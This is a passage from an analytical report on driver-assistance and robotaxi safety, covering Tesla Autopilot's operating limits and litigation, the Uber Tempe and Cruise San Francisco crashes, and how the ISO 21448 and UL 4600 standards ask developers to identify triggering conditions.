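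General Motors used this kind of limit in Super Cruise, a hands-free system launched on the Cadillac CT6 in 2017. At launch, it worked only on divided highways with controlled access that the company had mapped. Ford later restricted the hands-free mode of BlueCruise to approved stretches of divided highway, although drivers could still use lane centring elsewhere with their hands on the wheel. Kelley Blue Book's *Washington Post Challenges Tesla on Autopilot* notes that other carmakers often limit where their systems work.

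The CT6 was on sale before the Delray Beach crash, so a carmaker could already put a map-based limit into production. Such a limit might not have saved the driver, who might have been just as inattentive without Autopilot. But steering by hand would have required him to look up often enough to stay in his lane.

A limit based on road access directly addresses crossing trailers by keeping the system off the roads where they normally occur, but it does not address hazards on permitted roads. The Tesla that hit a stopped fire truck in Culver City was on a freeway, where such a limit would have allowed Autopilot to run.

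### The 2017 recommendations

In September 2017, the NTSB made two recommendations to Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo, all of which sold cars with Level 2 systems. It asked them to limit each system to the conditions it was designed for and to find better ways of sensing whether the driver was engaged. It also asked NHTSA for a way to verify that manufacturers had set such limits.

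The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, had already told NHTSA in 2016 that driving systems should enforce their own design domains instead of relying on users to do so. In its report, the NTSB asked Tesla specifically to make this change, eighteen months before the Delray Beach crash.

In comments to NHTSA, the NTSB (2021) listed both recommendations as "Open—Acceptable Response" for the other five manufacturers and "Open—Unacceptable Response" for Tesla. The NTSB does not yet consider an open recommendation complete, so the acceptable rating does not prove that all five had installed a map-based limit.

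In February 2020, Robert Sumwalt, then chair of the NTSB, complained that Tesla had not replied to the agency's recommendations in 881 days, although the agency asks for an answer within 90. Tesla still had not responded when his successor, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to its chief executive, Elon Musk, in October 2021, according to *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021). She wrote after Tesla decided to let more drivers request a trial version of Full Self-Driving, its more capable driver-assistance software. Homendy objected that Tesla was expanding the software before fixing "the very design shortcomings" implicated in earlier fatal crashes (Insurance Journal, 2021).

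Tesla told the NTSB that design-domain limits did not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The NTSB replied that the industry's own definitions treat the design domain of a Level 2 system as limited. Tesla's statement makes the triggering condition easier to classify. The company knew that drivers used Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, and it accepted this as the driver's decision.

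NHTSA declined to develop the verification method, saying it had "no current plans" to do so. It said it would use its enforcement powers if it found incidents "in which a system did not perform as designed", the same test it had applied after Williston. Taken literally, that test excludes the crossing-trailer problem, because Autopilot had worked as designed.

NHTSA had some reason to be cautious. It usually lets manufacturers develop a new technology before it writes a standard. Electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, first appeared on cars in the 1990s, but NHTSA did not require it on all new light vehicles until September 2011. A detailed rule written in 2017 might have locked in an immature design. But the NTSB had asked only for a way to check that each manufacturer enforced the limits it had set, which would not have required NHTSA to choose a technology.

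NHTSA also had a broader basis for action in its own 2016 guidance, where it wrote that a system might pose an unreasonable safety risk if it failed to account for reasonably foreseeable driver inattention. The NTSB later criticised NHTSA for not thoroughly examining, in its Williston investigation, how drivers misused Autopilot or what would happen if they kept using it outside its design domain.

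The NTSB listed the assessment of design-domain risk among seven safety issues in its investigation of a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California (CollisionWeek, 2020). It concluded that NHTSA's failure to ensure limits on use outside the design domain compromised safety, and asked NHTSA to evaluate whether using Autopilot outside its domain posed an unreasonable risk.

NHTSA opened a new Autopilot investigation in 2021, which led to a recall in December 2023. When it closed the investigation, NHTSA wrote that Tesla's weak system for keeping drivers engaged was not appropriate for Autopilot's "permissive operating capabilities". This brought NHTSA closer to the NTSB's view, although a company could also reduce the mismatch NHTSA described by improving driver monitoring alone.

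Tesla had still not adopted the limit by late 2023. Its manual had become clearer and now described Autopilot as intended for controlled-access highways with "no cross traffic". But drivers could still turn it on anywhere, as Kelley Blue Book pointed out, including on roads with cross traffic, the triggering condition the manual had named.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked beyond it. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing next to the SUV. The crash killed Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured Angulo.

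Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla, arguing that the car was defective because it lacked a map-based limit, a camera to monitor the driver and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) supports part of the argument about road type. It states that Autopilot had restricted the car to 45 mph because of the type of road. The software could therefore distinguish this road from a freeway, but it lowered the maximum speed instead of preventing Autopilot from running.

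Tesla used the same facts to blame the driver. McGee was pressing the accelerator to hold about 60 mph, and the car had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he did so. He also testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that he was responsible for driving safely.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

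Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups supported Tesla in July. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argued that the three missing features were not customary in 2019 and that no car on sale that year would have prevented the crash. Under Florida law, a court must judge a product by the technical knowledge that existed when the company made it.

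That argument is more persuasive for out-of-lane braking than for a map-based limit. A car that braked for objects beside the road would have many more chances to brake for something harmless, and the groups warned of collisions with following traffic. A map-based limit doesn't carry that risk. Such limits were uncommon in 2019, but they were technically feasible, and General Motors already sold cars with one. The NTSB had also recommended in 2017 that Tesla limit Autopilot to suitable conditions.

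The groups' argument about causation is stronger. They describe McGee as steering with one hand and accelerating while he searched for the phone, and he might have done the same if Autopilot had been unavailable. But a driver who knows that nothing else is steering may be less willing to take his eyes off the road. The verdict does not settle the question, because the jury also heard about the missing camera, the missing braking feature and the adequacy of Tesla's warnings.

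Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also sided with Tesla, asking the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. If the court upheld Tesla's liability, they wanted it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, or about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-oriented legal group, filed a brief for Tesla on the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

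### Should the driver decide?

Tesla argues that drivers should choose where to use Autopilot because the system, when used properly, is beneficial on all classes of road. It calls withholding such technology from more people "morally indefensible". In the last quarter of 2022, the company recorded one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.40 million miles in Teslas whose drivers were not using it. If Tesla is right, a map-based limit would prevent some crossing-truck crashes but cause other crashes by removing assistance from roads where it helps.

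The published totals cannot establish that Autopilot makes driving safer, because they mix different kinds of road. Suppose Autopilot had no effect, and cars crashed once every 4 million miles on freeways and once every million miles elsewhere. If 90 per cent of Autopilot miles but only 30 per cent of manual miles were on freeways, the totals would be one crash per 3.1 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.3 million without it. Autopilot would look more than twice as safe only because a larger share of its miles were on freeways.

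Tesla also compares its figures with a US average of one crash per 652,000 miles. This comparison is even weaker, because NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, a minority of the crashes police record.

Leaving the decision to the driver has a practical advantage, because a driver can see that a road is empty, flooded or full of cyclists, whereas a map may show only that it has junctions. Steering assistance could be useful to an attentive driver on a quiet divided road, even if a truck might occasionally cross. But the driver needs to know what the software cannot detect, and the NTSB concluded from the Williston driver's pattern of use that he did not understand its limits.

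Tesla does not apply the principle consistently either. It did not let the Williston driver engage Autopilot without a seat belt, and it capped the Key Largo car's speed because of the road. Since Tesla had already restricted Autopilot in some conditions regardless of what the driver wanted, its choice to allow Autopilot on roads with cross traffic needs a justification specific to those roads.

The evidence against Tesla's policy is incomplete too. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Owners Use Autopilot Where It's Not Designed To Work*, the Washington Post found at least eight serious crashes on unsuitable roads. Nobody can turn that count into a crash rate or compare it with manual driving without knowing how many miles drivers covered on such roads with Autopilot on. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report both crashes and miles driven with their systems on.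 NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order does not require them to report the miles.

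## Pressure to keep deploying at Uber and Cruise, 2018–2023

Tesla explained its decision to leave Autopilot available on roads with cross traffic mainly in statements to regulators and the public. More internal evidence is available from Uber and Cruise, which were both developing automated driving systems. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged another along a San Francisco street in October 2023. Investigators, lawyers and reporters later obtained recorded data, training details and emails from inside the companies.

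### The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, outside a crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The car had a lidar (a laser rangefinder), eight radars and eleven cameras. None of them failed, and the system tracked her from 5.6 seconds before impact. The following sequence comes from the recorded data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

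| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
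| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it had no record of her walking across the road. It then predicted her path from the typical goal of her new class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. The software switched between these two incorrect predictions, both of which placed her outside the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

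Uber had also not designed the software to assign pedestrians a goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Because its classification of Herzberg kept changing, it lost its only way of predicting that she would cross.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, but she kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room.

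### Limits on braking

Uber limited the car's automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), and the braking could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a crash required more than this, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It gave no alert when this delay began. Afterwards it braked up to the limit if that would still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

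In Tempe, 1.2 seconds remained before impact, and the delay took up all but the last 0.2. Even without the delay, the limits would have kept the brakes from reaching 0.71 g, which took 1.4 seconds at the permitted rate. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to the low or mid 30s.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms. The concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although drivers also hit cars that have stopped for a good reason. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might make technical sense, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake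 hard when a crash was unavoidable.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The braking system began braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The car did not have to stop completely to avoid her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favoured Volvo. But Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

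Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 with the Volvo system left on, after moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command would take priority. The technical obstacle was therefore real, but the two companies overcame it in nine months.

### One operator instead of two

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to make up for these limits. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time. It gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

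Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that this allowed it to run more cars and that a new tablet had made the recording easier. Morris (2018) reported in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that some employees had safety concerns about the change. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including Cruise, used two people.

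Uber also had evidence that its operators did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it checked video from cameras inside the cars and identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Phone use by operators was therefore a reasonably foreseeable misuse. But supervisors rarely reviewed the videos unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's.

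### What Uber knew about people crossing the road

Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for jaywalkers. Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during tests. At the crash site, the median of North Mill Avenue had a brick pattern that looked like a path, with four signs beside it telling people not to cross. The signs suggest that the city expected people to cross there. Jaywalking was therefore a familiar condition, even though ten years of crash records for that stretch showed no pedestrian injuries.

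Uber's trainers had therefore identified the triggering condition, but Uber had not designed its software to handle it. This is closest to an accepted condition, with the operator expected to compensate. It is doubtful that anyone at Uber weighed the decision in those terms, because the self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. After the crash, Uber changed the software to include crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible pedestrian goal and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

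Other warnings concerned the programme as a whole. According to company documents described in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), the cars had trouble in construction zones and next to tall vehicles. Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between operator interventions in Arizona, while Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles in California. The comparison is loose because the companies drove in different places and may have counted interventions differently.

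Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to The Information, which published the email. Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February (SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018)). That rate, about 14 events in a month, is much higher than the 37 in about 18 months on the NTSB's list, perhaps because the list covers only cars in autonomous mode. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he also proposed putting a second person back in each car.

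The published parts of Miller's warning concern poor software and poor operators, not people crossing away from crosswalks. They are good evidence that executives had heard about weak safeguards, but weaker evidence that they had been warned about this triggering condition. Uber also had only five days to act on the warning, although it had known for months that employees had doubts about using single operators.

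### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had designed its cars to stay where they were after some types of collision and to pull out of traffic after others. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise told NHTSA that the software had wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and so directed the car to pull over. The problem could arise when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

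Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before the first impact. In a summary of the findings, Cruise also described a mapping error as a contributing factor. The car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane, so it unnecessarily tried to pull over.

Uber's trainers had prepared operators for jaywalkers, but Cruise described no earlier incident of this kind in its recall filing, and the filing's chronology began with the crash. Cruise therefore seems to have missed the condition rather than knowingly accepted it. Someone could have anticipated it, since a person hit by a car may well end up in front of or under the car, but that is a judgement made in hindsight, and no dated record supports it.

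Cruise estimated that the same weakness could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software in 950 cars. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have such a collision once every three and a half months to three years. An individual car might never have one, and a small fleet could run for years without revealing the weakness. Cruise updated the software and said that, with the update, the car in the crash would have stayed still.

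### What Cruise told regulators

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. It accused the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved again after the first impact when the two met the day after the crash. On October 26, Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere. The company called the pause proactive, though it listed the California decision among the reasons.

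Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the meetings. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company showed journalists a version that stopped before its car hit the pedestrian.

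The lawyers did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, and instead blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. They had not interviewed the regulators, and their clients were the companies under review. The firm also did not examine vehicle safety, so its report is good evidence of how Cruise managed the aftermath but does not show whether the company should have been operating the cars.

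Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions and said it was "profoundly remorseful". Its chief executive left, and nine other people, including leaders from its legal and safety teams, left in December.

### Reports about children and holes in the road

On November 6, 2023, The Intercept reported on internal Cruise documents about two other weaknesses. According to the passage quoted in Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*, Cruise knew that its cars had trouble recognising children in some situations and might hit them, and that the cars struggled to detect large holes in the road. In one test, a car recognised a child-sized dummy but still hit it at 28 mph, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*.

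Cruise replied that its software had detected children but had failed to classify them as children, a group it treated with extra caution because they behave unpredictably. It added that its cars had outperformed a human benchmark in pre-deployment tests of critical situations involving children, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children*. The distinction between detection and classification matters less than Cruise implied, because Uber's car detected Herzberg for 5.6 seconds and still hit her after misclassifying her and mispredicting her path. A Cruise car might still treat an unrecognised child as cautiously as any other pedestrian, which is more caution than Uber's software gave an unknown object, but it would not add the extra margin that Cruise considered necessary for children.

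These documents show that the condition was already known, but the reporting does not connect them to any crash in which a Cruise car hit a child. NHTSA had opened an inquiry into Cruise cars and pedestrians that October and, according to 404 Media, said the total number of relevant incidents was unknown.

### The incentive to keep operating

A company that restricts a driving system immediately loses fares or sales and collects less data from its cars. Customers and investors may also conclude that the technology is not ready. If the company leaves the system unrestricted, it will probably lose nothing that month. A crash may be years away, and much of the harm will fall on people who never bought the product.

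Suppose a restriction would cost a company $1 million a month and prevent one fatal crash every two years. Each crash would do $30 million of harm, of which the company would pay $10 million. Over two years, the restriction would be worth its $24 million cost because it would prevent $30 million of harm, but it would save the company only $10 million. The same comparison applies to equipment that adds to the cost of every car, such as the radar that Tesla later removed.

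Liability and regulation are meant to close this gap by making the company pay for more of the harm, but the penalties can be small. Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million over its disclosures and offered to pay $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). The indirect consequences were much larger. Cruise lost its permits, and Uber stopped road tests in all its cities for nine months. A company that took those consequences into account would have had a stronger reason to restrict its cars.

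Managers inside a company may look less far ahead. According to New York Times reporting quoted by Boing Boing (2018), Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving unit, and the Arizona team saw his planned visit as a critical chance to show progress. Uber also planned to start a driverless taxi service in Arizona by that December. A manager who delayed the work to deal with jaywalkers would have faced the consequences of the delay within weeks, whereas a crash might have happened under a different manager or not at all.

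### Evidence about motive

The clearest evidence of commercial pressure at Uber is its statement to investigators that using one operator per car let it run more cars. Uber accepted less supervision of each car to do this, although it believed that the tablet made the tradeoff reasonable.

The evidence on braking is more ambiguous. In November 2017, a member of Uber's product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a year-end demonstration, according to documents seen by Business Insider. Two days later, engineers said by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. Employees told the outlet that this was partly to impress Khosrowshahi with a smooth ride.

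In the email itself, the engineers gave a different reason, writing that sudden manoeuvres carried "real-world risk" if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. This fits what Uber later told the NTSB about false alarms. Brad Templeton's blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* explains why the two motives are hard to separate. A car cannot brake for everything its sensors might have detected, and a developer can make the ride smoother by "turning down the dial and braking for less". The same change reduces false alarms and pleases passengers, so neither the change nor its timing proves which motive the engineers had.

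Business Insider also overstated the restriction, writing that the car could not brake hard in an emergency. The NTSB wrote in its final report a year later that the car could brake at up to 0.71 g after the delay if this would prevent a crash.

Uber acknowledged in a safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Counting miles without human help, for example, could make an operator reluctant to take over. The company told Business Insider that it had paid milestone bonuses to only a few people and had ended them. Khosrowshahi told employees "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

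There is much less published evidence about Cruise's motives. The internal documents are evidence that the company knew about weaknesses with children and holes while its cars were on the road. They do not establish whether managers kept operating for money or because they believed the remaining risk was acceptable.

### How a known defect comes to seem normal

A company can keep running a system with a known defect without anyone deciding to put money ahead of safety. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this can happen. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. After earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas had damaged such seals. They analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and approved the next flight. When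 that shuttle returned safely, they came to expect such damage, and somewhat worse damage on a later flight alarmed them less. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule, although she thought that pressure to launch had shaped what they considered normal.

Uber's record fits the pattern in some respects. Its fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators regularly met jaywalkers. A trip on which an operator braked for a jaywalker would end safely, but it was evidence about the software and an attentive operator together. It gave little support for relying on the same software with one operator and less oversight.

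Completing 50,000 trips without a death is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. At a risk of one death per 17,000 trips, a fleet would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of recording no deaths in 50,000 trips. A team that treated such a record as proof of safety could therefore have accepted a very high risk.

On a smaller scale, Vasquez could easily have learned from her own experience that looking away was safe. About 23 minutes before the crash, on her first loop of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same section of road, and nothing happened. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had never received a reprimand.

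No published document shows Uber's engineers arguing that jaywalkers were harmless because earlier trips had gone well, so applying Vaughan's explanation to them is an inference. The explanation is a poor fit for the Cruise dragging, because the company had no known series of similar collisions to get used to. It fits the reports about children better, because Cruise knew of the weakness and kept running its cars.

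### Companies that did restrict use

Some companies limited their systems before a crash despite incentives not to. In 2017, General Motors launched Super Cruise only on mapped, divided highways. A limit at launch is easier to accept than a later one, because no customer loses a feature they have already paid for. The Information reported that Cruise repeatedly postponed its robotaxi service, originally planned for 2018, because of technical problems. The Intercept reported that Cruise had run fewer driverless cars in the daytime to avoid children, which reduced encounters with children but did not fix the software.

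Uber's restrictions after Tempe were much tighter. It returned with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a maximum speed of 25 mph instead of 45. With equally hard braking, a car stops from 25 mph in less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms at 25 mph. This suggests that a narrower design domain can make a safer braking policy practical, though it does not prove the change would have worked at 45 mph.

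Companies can therefore resist the pressure to some extent, as Waymo also did years later when it suspended freeway trips. But Uber acted only after a death, and Cruise did not fully pause until California had suspended its permits.

### The cost of delay

Developers have a serious argument against restriction. Cruise pointed out that car collisions kill more than 40,000 people a year in the United States and said that autonomous vehicles could greatly reduce the number over time. If a mature system would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay in reaching that point would result in more than 300 additional deaths, far more than any test programme has caused.

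This argument holds only if a restriction delays the whole technology, not just one company. Waymo and General Motors continued their road tests when Uber stopped. A crash can also cause more delay than the precaution that would have prevented it. Putting a second person back in each car would have slowed Uber's programme, but the crash stopped its road tests for nine months.

For a system already in service, the argument holds only if the system is safer than human drivers. Even then, it does not justify running the system everywhere. Suppose human drivers would have ten serious crashes over a certain number of miles, nine in ordinary conditions and one in a rare, difficult condition. Over the same miles, the system would have four in each. Its total of eight makes it safer overall, but if the company restricts it to ordinary conditions and people drive the rest, the total falls to five.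 In this example, withdrawing the system completely would lead to a higher number of serious crashes than restricting it, and so would letting it run in the condition its developer knows it handles badly.

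## Standards that ask developers to list triggering conditions, from 2019

A developer can keep a driving system away from a condition it handles badly only if someone has identified the condition first. When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, the car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, covered faults but gave little guidance on functional insufficiencies. ISO and UL, a US standards organisation, published three documents addressing this gap between January 2019 and June 2022.

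### The three documents

ISO/PAS 21448 came first, in January 2019, as an interim specification for emergency braking and Level 1 and 2 driver assistance. ISO used the term "triggering event" and gave the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. An annex showed how to set an acceptable false alarm rate. A company could claim compliance by listing the document's objectives and arguing that it had achieved them. Everything else, including the examples, was guidance.

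In April 2020, UL published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive with no human supervision (UL, 2020). Under it, the developer writes a safety case, which *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy* (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020) divides into claims about safety, arguments for the claims and evidence for the arguments. The standard also lists hazards and other topics, called prompt elements, all of which the developer must consider.

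The scope section of the third edition (UL, 2023) lets a developer exclude a listed item from the design domain, but the developer must argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. Snow is one of UL's examples. A car not meant to drive in snow may still encounter snow that nobody forecast, so its developer has to show that the car can stop in its lane and that such stops will be rare enough to accept.

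If UL 4600 applied to Autopilot, Tesla's instruction to use Autosteer on roads with entry and exit ramps would not meet this requirement, because it does not address what happens when drivers use the system elsewhere. The standard does not apply to Autopilot because it does not cover whether a human can supervise a vehicle effectively. For the same reason, it would not have covered Uber's reliance on a single operator in Tempe.

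ISO 21448, the full standard, replaced the interim specification in June 2022. ISO extended the scope to Levels 1 to 5 and added a clause on monitoring cars after customers start using them. This edition is still current, though under review.

### The procedure in ISO 21448

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, summarise the standard clause by clause. The developer's tasks are as follows:

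1. Specify the function, its design domain and how the car should drive (Clause 5).
2. Identify hazards, such as a collision because the car fails to brake. Rate each one for severity, for exposure (how often the car is in a situation where it matters) and for controllability (how easily the people involved could avoid harm). Set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk (Clause 6).
3. List the functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause each hazard, and judge the system's response against the criteria (Clause 7).
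4. If the risk is too high, modify the design or restrict its use (Clause 8).
5. Plan the tests and run them on the known scenarios (Clauses 9 and 10).
6. Search for unknown hazardous scenarios (Clause 11).
7. Evaluate the remaining risk and decide whether to release the system (Clause 12).
8. Monitor the system in the field and return new problems to the start of the process (Clause 13).

Developers rate hazards under Clause 6 before looking for their causes. If a hazard falls in the lowest class for severity or controllability, the developer may treat its risk as reasonable and need not look for triggering conditions.

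The standard also sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. A low sun that hides the car ahead is an unknown hazardous scenario until the developer lists it, when it becomes a known one. Developers are meant to shrink the known hazardous area through design changes and restrictions, and to find unknown hazardous scenarios through exploratory testing.

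"Unknown" here means unknown to a particular developer, so an unknown condition can still be foreseeable. Suzuki warned Baleno owners in the manual that the car's radar might not detect trucks with low backs, but a team at another company that had never read the manual could still be unaware of that condition.

### A chain across a driveway

A driverless taxi's trip might end in a small car park where the owner hangs a steel chain one centimetre thick between two posts at the entrance each evening. Robotaxis later hit real chains and gates. Even a team that followed the standards' procedure could lose track of the chain as a triggering condition at several points.

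While specifying the design domain, the team might exclude closed entrances and rely on its map to avoid them, but a map made at noon would show this entrance as open. UL discusses a similar problem with unpaved roads that have no lane markings. A developer who excludes them must also be able to identify paved roads that have lost their markings during resurfacing.

A low severity score can also end the analysis too early. If the team rates the general hazard of failing to brake for an obstacle, the severity is high and the analysis continues. But if it rates hitting a lightweight barrier at low speed as a separate hazard, it may choose the lowest severity class, since a chain at 10 mph will probably only scratch the car. The analysis then stops before anyone asks why the sensors missed the chain. The same weakness could be far more serious with a fallen power line, or at an entrance that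 cars approach at 25 mph.

A team developing a Level 2 system could also stop its analysis here by relying on the driver to prevent the crash. It would rate the hazard as easy to control on the assumption that the driver is attentive and would brake. That rating can't be justified this way for a driverless taxi, because nobody is in the driver's seat.

When the team lists triggering conditions, it may write only "stationary obstacle". In January 2019, Koopman and Fratrik published much more detailed lists in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, based on their work with autonomous vehicle projects. Their obstacles include kerbs, guard rails, spills and downed power lines, but not chains. The power line is the most useful prompt for thinking of a chain, because it is also thin.

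Thinness matters because a lidar samples the scene with separate beams. Beams 0.2 degrees apart vertically are about 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so most of them pass above or below the chain. At 5 metres they are less than 2 centimetres apart. A sagging chain will cross several beams even at 20 metres, but it returns only a few points, and software that discards small groups of points to avoid braking for leaves or dust may discard the chain as well. An engineer who reads only "stationary obstacle" has no reason to check for this.

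The team might also judge the chain too rare to matter. If drivers come across a closed chain once every 500,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would see one about every 42 years. But a fleet of 1,500 taxis, each covering 100 miles a day, would come across one every three or four days. For this reason, Koopman and Fratrik warned against dismissing conditions as "unlikely".

If the chain is still on the list, the team can limit the taxi's speed at entrances. A car that brakes moderately (0.4 g) after a half-second delay needs about 5 metres to stop from 10 mph and more than 21 metres from 25 mph. At the lower speed, the taxi could stop within the distance at which the beams are close together.

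That remedy can fail if the team tests only an easy version of the condition, such as a thick yellow plastic chain in daylight with a sign hanging from the middle, instead of a thin rusty one at night. The scoring can also be too lenient. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that missing an object in one sensor frame may be harmless, while missing it repeatedly during the approach can cause a collision. A test that counted the chain as detected after a single frame would not distinguish an isolated miss from repeated ones.

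An average miss rate can also hide a failure to detect one kind of object. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), developers using UL 4600 must support their claims about perception with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. If one in 10,000 objects in the test data is a chain, missing every chain adds only 0.01 percentage points to the software's miss rate.

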